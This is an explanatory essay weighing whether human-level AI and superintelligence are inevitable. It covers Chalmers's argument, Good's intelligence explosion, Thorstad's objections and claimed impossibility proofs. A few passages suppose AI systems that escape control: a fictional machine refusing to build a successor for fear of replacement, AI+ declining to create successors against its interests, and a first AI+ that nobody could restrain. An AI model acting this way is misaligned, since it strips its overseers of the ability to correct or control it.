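# Is human-level AI, and then superintelligence, inevitable?

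## What the claim of inevitability says

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual domains. Many people in and around the technology industry hold that human-level AI is certain to come and that superintelligence is certain to follow. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* traces this confidence to the birth of the field, around a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The founders believed that machines could in principle reproduce every aspect of intelligence and that truly intelligent machines were only a matter of time.

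Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on language software, accepts that human-level AI may be possible but denies that it is inevitable. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he writes that whether it is possible is a "scientific unknown". The myth, he argues, is that we have already set out on "the path that will lead to human-level AI, and then superintelligence."

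Larson accepts that general AI is possible, although the book's title can suggest otherwise. In an interview, FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he reasoned that nature has produced general intelligence and people should eventually manage it too. Cox (2024), in a review also titled *The myth of artificial intelligence*, gives the thesis as a denial that general AI is inevitable "or even likely" on the current path of development. Denying that it is likely is a much stronger claim, because it requires a reason why the methods fall short and not just a live chance that they fail. Larson's reason is that they lack a kind of inference called abduction. He still saw no path from language models to AGI in Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025), although by 2026, in *After AI*, he conceded that Anthropic's models had since answered the hard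 language questions his book had posed.

### To human level, and beyond it

The inevitability claim covers two events, human-level AI and then superintelligence, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay for Microsoft, describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. The whole claim holds only if human-level AI is certain and superintelligence is certain once human-level AI exists. Otherwise, the chance of both is the product of the two probabilities. Someone who gives human-level AI a 95% chance, and superintelligence an 80% chance after that, should give the pair a 76% chance.

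*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, considers only what happens after AI reaches human level. It argues that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many copies work together, because engineers can copy a program, speed it up and give it more memory, none of which they can do to a brain. But it leaves the outcome open, saying that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out" and that progress under present methods may equally reach its limits by the end of the decade.

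How far apart human-level AI and superintelligence are depends on how each is defined. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI. They divide that adult's abilities into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and speed. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

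Four months later Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that language models had already reached human-level intelligence. They reasoned that general intelligence requires breadth and competence, not perfection, and that no person masters every task either. Chen told Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence."

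*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because no agreed list of tasks exists on which to compare them with a machine. Abandoning the term seems too strong a response, since anyone who uses it can stipulate a threshold. But the paper's objections are a good reason to ask for that threshold before arguing over whether AI will inevitably reach it.

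If Chen and colleagues are right that human-level AI already exists, nobody can now prevent it. That would not mean it was inevitable, just as a coin landing heads does not mean it was bound to land heads. Whether superintelligence is inevitable would remain an open question.

### Three readings of "inevitable"

People who call AI inevitable can mean at least three things. The weakest, the possibility reading, is that nothing in nature or mathematics rules out human-level AI. One working system would confirm it, and a sound proof that no machine can match people would refute it. Larson does not dispute this reading, and his remark about nature is in effect an argument for it.

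His main target is the path reading, which holds that extending present methods will lead to human-level AI and then superintelligence. Larger and better-trained versions of today's systems would confirm this reading by reaching both. A lasting plateau despite growing computing power and data would refute it, as would a success that depended on some new principle.

The word "extended" is ambiguous. Fernando Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) describes everything since 2020 as one paradigm, from training on ever more text, through tuning with human feedback and machine-made training data, to the recent focus on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Another observer could count three or four. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes to superintelligence. If a defender of the path reading calls every new technique an extension after the fact, or a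 critic calls every one a breakthrough, neither can be proved wrong. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an extension.

On the unstoppability reading, no choice by companies, governments or the public could prevent human-level AI or superintelligence. A lasting worldwide halt would refute this claim. Arrival despite a serious and well-enforced attempt at prevention would strongly support it, but arrival when nobody had tried to prevent it would be very little evidence either way.

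"Nobody will stop it" is also a different claim from "nobody could stop it". In *After AI*, Larson writes that "nothing short of revolution" will stop Silicon Valley from following its chosen path. That is a forecast of what people will do, and it allows for an exception. Larson has also denied that the path leads to AGI, so a person can think the industry is more or less unstoppable without thinking it is on the way to AGI. Borretti holds nearly the opposite view, finding it reasonable to think that engineers can build machines that do the brain's work better than the brain, but rejecting inevitability because people can decline to build them.

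People mix these readings in conversation. Someone might argue that the brain is a physical object, so a machine can do what it does, and that machines get better every year. They might conclude that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so a law against it would be pointless. The premise about the brain supports only the possibility reading. The yearly improvement is some evidence for the path reading, though it doesn't guarantee that machines will reach superintelligence. The conclusion about laws doesn't follow, because neither premise is about laws or about what would happen to the yearly improvement if the money stopped. Similarly, physics may allow a bridge over a strait and engineers may have a sound design for it, but a parliament can still refuse to pay.

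In Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes a better version of the claim. When asked whether anyone should build a technology that might kill us all, people commonly reply that AGI is too useful not to build, and that if one laboratory holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead. This version at least contains a premise about human behaviour that evidence can test.

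### Why the claim needs a date

In Borretti's own example of the slide, someone argues that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and concludes that we should build superintelligent AI today. But even if something will happen eventually, that is no reason to make it happen now. The jump in time is easy to miss because "inevitable" doesn't specify a date, and over the whole future, as Borretti notes, almost anything will happen.

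Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds human-level AI. The chance that it is built within *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% after ten years, 63% after a hundred and 99.3% after five hundred. Someone who thinks human-level AI is unlikely in any given decade can therefore call it nearly certain in the long run, just as someone who expects it next year would.

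Even in the very long run, the figure reaches 100% only if nothing can permanently prevent human-level AI first. Borretti remarks that human extinction is "inevitable" too, if only because of thermodynamics. If extinction came before superintelligence, humans would never build superintelligence. Suppose the example also includes a 0.25% yearly chance of an event that ends the attempt for good, such as extinction or a permanent ban, and that this event and the arrival of human-level AI cannot both happen in the same year. The chance that human-level AI ever arrives is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%, however long one waits. The claim that "almost anything will happen" therefore cannot hold for both of two outcomes that exclude each other.

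An undated claim is also nearly untestable. A year without human-level AI does not count against it, because human-level AI could still arrive later. Only something that ruled it out for all future years would refute the claim, such as a proof of impossibility or human extinction.

Borretti's remedy is to write "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. The essay's example is "AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI is 10-inevitable", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. Counted from the essay's date, 31 August 2026, this means human-level AI by the end of August 2031 and superintelligence by the end of August 2036. A smaller *n* makes a stronger claim, because anything 5-inevitable is also 10-inevitable, but not the reverse. The claim about AGI is false if the first deadline passes without human-level AI, but Borretti thinks the whole claim is already false, mainly because so few companies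 and people can push the frontier forward.

A date makes it possible to disprove the claim, but not to prove it. The arrival of human-level AI in 2030 would fit 5-inevitability and a modest 60% forecast equally well. The date is also of little use without a standard for what counts as human-level AI. By Chen and colleagues' standard, the AGI half of the bet was won before Borretti wrote it down. But less than a year before the essay, Hendrycks and colleagues scored the best model they tested at not much more than halfway to AGI.

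### Why "90% likely by 2050" is not "inevitable"

A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 is confident, but still leaves a 10% chance that it won't. Some of that 10% may consist of futures in which people decide to stop developing it. The difference between likely and inevitable therefore matters in practice to anyone who wants to avoid human-level AI. A treaty that raised the chance of avoiding it from 10% to 20% would double that chance, but no treaty could prevent human-level AI by 2050 if it were inevitable.

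More evidence can shrink the gap but not close it. Expressed as odds, 90% is nine to one. Suppose the forecaster then learns something that is ten times as likely if human-level AI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't. The odds rise to ninety to one, or 98.9%. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong raises them to nine hundred to one, or 99.9%, but no finite number of such pieces brings them to 100%. A person who starts at 100% can never come down, because the same rule multiplies a zero chance of being wrong by the strength of the evidence, which always gives zero. This is the mathematical reason for Borretti's claim that fixing a probability at 100% "distorts your thinking".

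In ordinary speech 99.9% would pass for inevitable, and it would be pedantic to object. Ninety per cent should not pass.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Larson's case against the path reading, and several of the experiments that test it, rely on a distinction the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew between three kinds of inference. Wet streets can illustrate all three.

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Rain makes the streets wet and it is raining, so the streets are wet. Induction goes from observed cases to a general pattern or to further cases. The streets have been wet after every rainfall so far, so they will be wet after the next one. Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The streets are wet and rain would explain that, so perhaps it has been raining. The guess may be wrong, because a fire hydrant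 could have burst instead, as Larson pointed out to FARSIGHT. One then looks around and corrects the hypothesis.

Larson's grander example is Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' motions before much data favoured the idea. According to The New Atlantis, Larson holds that the hand-written rules of early AI worked by deduction and that today's machine learning works by induction.

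Induction and abduction are harder to separate than the wet streets example suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues define induction as discovering "the underlying principles or rules" that determine how a phenomenon behaves, which includes much of what Larson would call abduction. The same test result can therefore count for or against Larson, depending on whose definition the tester used.

Philosophical arguments and claimed proofs mostly concern the possibility reading. Evidence on the path reading includes tests of abduction, trends in computing power and benchmark scores, AI systems' performance in research, and expert forecasts. Evidence on unstoppability comes mainly from historical cases in which people stopped or slowed a technology, along with studies of who calls AI inevitable and why.

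## Arguments from first principles that machines will match and surpass people

The simplest argument for human-level AI is that the human brain is a physical object and already has general intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no good reason to think the brain is an exception. If he is right, the laws of nature allow a machine to have human-level intelligence, because the brain is such a machine.

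The brain's existence alone proves only that some physical system can be generally intelligent, not that engineers can build one or that a computer could be one. Similarly, the Sun proves that a physical system can run on nuclear fusion for billions of years, but engineers still have to work out how to build a fusion power station. Chalmers considers two ways to get from the brain to a machine, copying the brain itself or repeating the process that produced it.

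### Copying the brain

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be human-level AI. He concludes that human-level AI will arrive in that time, unless something keeps people from using this ability.

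In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good estimated that a crude simulation of all the neurons in a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, and thought even that would be hard to raise without first building the machine.

Critics of the argument include the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that human-level AI need not be a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he also thinks those processes are part of nature, so engineers might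 build a device that uses them. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the brain is physical but deny that anyone could model so complex a system well enough to reproduce it. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, in which nonphysical processes help to drive behaviour and may be impossible to reproduce. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

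The premise that people will be able to emulate a brain is less certain than the premise that the brain is a machine. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes, which is true in principle but ignores the practical difficulty. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he gives what he calls "seat-of-the-pants estimates" of how long emulation will take. He expects simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity by the end of this century. He allows another century for the remaining structure of neurons and of the brain as a whole, and a third for the body and its surroundings. On these estimates, emulation looks like a reasonable long-run bet but not a certainty.

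### Repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a flaw in the argument from evolution. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. We can therefore infer very little from evolution's success on Earth about how much luck was involved.

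The possibility reading still holds despite this flaw, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible, however lucky the Earth was. But the flaw weakens the inference from "evolution did it" to "engineers will do it before long", because engineers can't count on that kind of luck.

Shulman and Bostrom then look for evidence that luck cannot explain away. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved memory and tool use independently, so those abilities probably did not depend on a rare accident. But the accident could have come earlier, in the nervous system that all these animals inherited, or later, between a crow's intelligence and a person's, since no other surviving species has reached the human level. Under the self-indication assumption, a contested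 principle of reasoning about observers, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. Accepting it would almost settle the question in favour of intelligence evolving easily, though Shulman and Bostrom note that this would be a strong conclusion about biology drawn from almost no biological evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether a computer could rerun evolution. They estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. At the rate of progress they cite, tenfold every 6.7 years, a century would raise that by about fifteen orders of magnitude, to roughly the bottom of the range. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation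 needed by selecting only for intelligence, which evolution never did, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

After reading them, Chalmers demoted the evolutionary argument to a supporting role and rested his case mainly on emulation. AI developers have instead used machine learning, which Chalmers also listed in 2010 as a possible path, and they have progressed faster than he expected. He wrote then that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100. If Chen and colleagues are right that language models already have human-level intelligence, those models are more direct proof than the brain that human-level AI is possible.

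### Searle's objection

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough to produce a mind. He imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in a Chinese story and questions about it, and he passes back the symbols that the rules prescribe. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running those rules as a program wouldn't understand the story either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

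Many people in the field replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the matching in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can insist that a second system in his head understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle objects that the only evidence for this is the correct answers, and the dispute is about whether correct answers are sufficient evidence of understanding.

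The question of inevitability doesn't depend on whether Searle is right, because he grants that his room answers questions about stories as well as a person would. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This report also defines human-level AI by performance. Anyone who defines it to require understanding can use Searle's argument to deny that a program alone will ever qualify, but should still expect the program to do the same tasks.

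Searle accepts that machines can think, because he holds that brains are thinking machines and that anything with the same causal powers could think too. To cast real doubt on whether human-level AI is possible, a critic would have to argue that machines without understanding will fail at some task that people can do. Larson argues this about abduction, and experiments can test his claim.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

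A machine that matched people might go no further. Good's 1965 paper contains the classic argument that it would.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers adds a step that Good left unstated: if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer, could design one better than itself. The new machine could do the same. Good writes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

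Good jumps from what the machine could do to what would "unquestionably" happen. He considered one obstacle, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. That deals with a machine worried about being replaced, but not with one whose owners forbid it to improve anything, or one that finds each improvement harder than the last.

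Good also had to explain why anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could already make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". He gave no reason for this estimate, although his step from human-level AI to superintelligence depends on it.

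I. J. Good, who founded the argument, thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. He was less certain that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He thought it "more probable than not", but no one did.

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody in which a superteacher is someone trained to teach better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and the result would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how far the process could go. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so to be convincing, Good's argument must rely on something particular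 to designing machines. Larson, for one, denies that any such thing exists.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. With his time limits filled in, the argument runs as follows:

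1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist within centuries.

The arguments from emulation and evolution are meant to establish that human-level AI will exist. For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on the observation that people soon improve on almost any computer product. He calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children, he notes, produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, because a better emulation is a more faithful copy, not a more intelligent one. So the route he relies on most to reach human level is a poor way to go beyond it. He replies that emulated brains on fast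 hardware could help to find a better method. Machine learning, which produces today's AI, avoids the difficulty because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, so this step looks better supported now than it did in 2010.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion in mathematical form. Let δ be the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to its designer's. If each system can design a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, then after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ, which eventually passes any threshold. With δ at 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, reaching a hundred times the starting level takes 49 generations.

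This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says it might fail if, for example, a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. Proportionate gains could also begin with a 10% improvement, so someone who observed only the first generation could not tell whether superintelligence was on its way.

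He defends the thesis only briefly. He thinks a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that produce a gain of more than 10%, and he gives Alan Turing as an example. He suggests that Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Two years later he conceded that he had no "knockdown argument" that AI++ was possible, and said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

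The argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can create still better programmers. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Scientific ability might, but he is less sure about wisdom. A machine that improved without limit at programming and at little else would not be superintelligent.

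### The defeaters

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motives. People might lose interest in building AI+, or might use legal, financial or military means to prevent others from building it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would be against their interests.

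The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk and was unimpressed. Writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he took the clause "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the conclusion true whatever happened. The published definition of a defeater is narrower, so the argument could be wrong. If intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, or if each generation's gains shrink to nothing, then one of the premises is false, because neither case counts as a defeater.

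But the clause severely limits the conclusion. Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely reason for superintelligence not to arrive. His conclusion covers only what will happen if people and machines keep using their abilities, and he says outright that nothing internal to AI can rule out their stopping.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

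This claim is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion. Thorstad points out that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew at 2% a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. He offers both as examples of growth too slow for an explosion as most writers picture it. But twenty years is within the "decades" that Chalmers allows, so someone could accept all of Thorstad's doubts about an explosion happening within months and still expect superintelligence within a generation of AI+.

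Thorstad's first objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often fades. A well-known model from 1960 projected that world population would reach infinity by 2026, but growth slowed. This is a good reason not to be certain of an explosion, and so to reject inevitability, but it doesn't show that growth will stop at any particular level. A slower rise to superintelligence is also a less extraordinary claim, so it requires less evidence.

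Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because higher research spending made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. He adds that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

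The best reply uses Thorstad's own example of chips, which kept improving because research effort grew faster than the difficulty. AI researchers would be software, so their number and speed could grow as AI improves. Chalmers made a similar point against an earlier critic. Even if AI could never become much cleverer than people in kind, he wrote, a system that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be something close to AI++. Thorstad also notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity. Philosophy can't settle whether effort will grow faster than difficulty in AI research, because the answer depends on returns that have to be measured.

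He then turns to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a computation, the whole computation can run at most ten times faster, however fast that part becomes. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion over a weekend, but a weaker one to a rise over several decades, because engineers would have time to build the factories and redesign the slow tenth of the computation.

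Physics sets limits too. Thorstad observes that the best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that packing in more of them risks overheating the chip. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. His reply seems right, but the brain proves only that physics permits human-level intelligence, not that it permits anything higher.

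Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

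How much this proves depends on the unit of measurement. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure on which performance does grow exponentially. Researchers have since proposed one, the length of task that AI systems can complete, but nobody has shown that it measures intelligence in the sense Chalmers needs.

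Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the positive case for an intelligence explosion. The example of Turing is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't establish what happens after many rounds of improvement. Citing Turing also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they didn't design computers.

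He finds a similar weakness in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the rate is constant, and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom supports the case for falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort put into improving chips rose enormously over that period, so their history suggests that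 recalcitrance rises.

Thorstad therefore removes the main grounds for being sure of an intelligence explosion, but doesn't give strong grounds for being sure that AI will stay near the human level. The argument for superintelligence holds if improvements in AI keep leading to enough further improvements, or if the speed and number of AI systems can compensate when they don't. Both conditions are plausible, but neither follows from the definition of intelligence, as it would have to for Good to be justified in saying "unquestionably".

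### Whether anyone could stop it

These arguments don't support the unstoppability reading, because all of Chalmers's premises could be true in a world that never builds superintelligence. Suppose that people can build human-level AI and extend it, and that every generation of AI can design a better one. If governments banned the work and enforced the ban, those premises would still be true, because they are about abilities, and people who obey a ban still have the ability they aren't using.

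An argument that superintelligence is unstoppable also needs a premise about human behaviour. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find one in the work of Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the term "singularity". Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to get it first. Fisher and Severini think this "competition explosion" belongs alongside the mechanisms in Chalmers's account. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a broader premise, "Gabor's law", that people end up doing everything that is technologically possible. Either premise would complete the argument if it were true without exception. But both are generalisations about history, and a single technology that people could have built and chose not to would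 refute Gabor's law.

Chalmers heard the argument from competition when he discussed these issues at West Point. The cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. Chalmers also doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. These are serious reasons to expect a ban to be difficult, but they concern strategy and politics, not the nature of intelligence.

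The case for calling superintelligence unstoppable is strongest once the first AI+ exists. Chalmers considers a system that greatly values creating still more intelligent systems. If it were the first AI+, he says, the rest might well be inevitable, since nobody could restrain it. If other AI+ systems came first, they might keep it under control. So human choices could stop affecting whether superintelligence arrives, but only after people had built that first system.

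## Claimed proofs that human-level AI is impossible

A sound proof that human-level AI is impossible would refute the claim that it is inevitable. Two groups of researchers think they have one. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can create human-level AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that human-level AI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately describe the systems that produce intelligence.

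Both groups accept that a physical system produces human intelligence, and van Rooij and colleagues also accept that thinking is a form of computation. But both groups deny that engineers could reproduce human intelligence.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, trying to build human-level AI in ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample freely from a record of what people do in different situations, and the data contain no errors or bias. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the task is infeasible even for Ingenia, they reason, it must be infeasible for real engineers, who have worse data and fewer methods.

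They then state the task mathematically. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and each behaviour is a string of bits of some fixed length. A distribution 𝒟 gives the probability of each pair of situation and behaviour. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation *s*. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to take samples from 𝒟 and find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

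Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin can be tiny, but for large *n* it must be at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia's method may even fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success is above a similar minimum.

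The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, but the exponential 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and promises that one of two cases holds. The problem is to decide which. In the "perfect" case, an efficient program of length at most *k* always predicts *y* from *x*. In the "chance" case, no program of that length predicts *y* with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = ½ and *n* = 10,000, the margin over a coin toss is 1/2¹⁰⁰. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the problem is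 intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Ingenia could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. In the perfect case a good program exists, so some runs would find a program that beats chance. Even if only one run in a thousand succeeded, ten thousand runs would include at least one success with 99.995% probability. In the chance case no program of the permitted length could pass the test, however many times Ingenia tried. Ingenia could therefore tell from the best score which case holds. But no fast procedure can do that, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

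Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI that companies build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could quickly build the pieces and join them could quickly build the whole mind.

They apply the theorem directly to inevitability, arguing that anyone who claims the search for human-level AI is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it, and that no such procedure exists. This requirement is too strong, because intractability is about how fast a task gets harder as it grows, not how hard it is at any particular size. The time needed to open a combination lock by trial and error grows exponentially with the number of dials, but a three-dial lock has only a thousand combinations, and someone who spends an afternoon trying them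 all is bound to open it.

### Whether the theorem is about people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a more serious problem. The meaning of 𝒟 changes partway through the argument. In the definition of AI-by-Learning, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is the distribution supplied by Perfect-vs-Chance, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. A learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on some of the others, so the proof rules out only a method that works on all of them. Human-level AI does not require such a method, since people cannot learn every such distribution either.

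Guerzhoy exposes the gap by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step of the proof stays the same, so it would also prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, even though a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would likewise rule out feasibly learning the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

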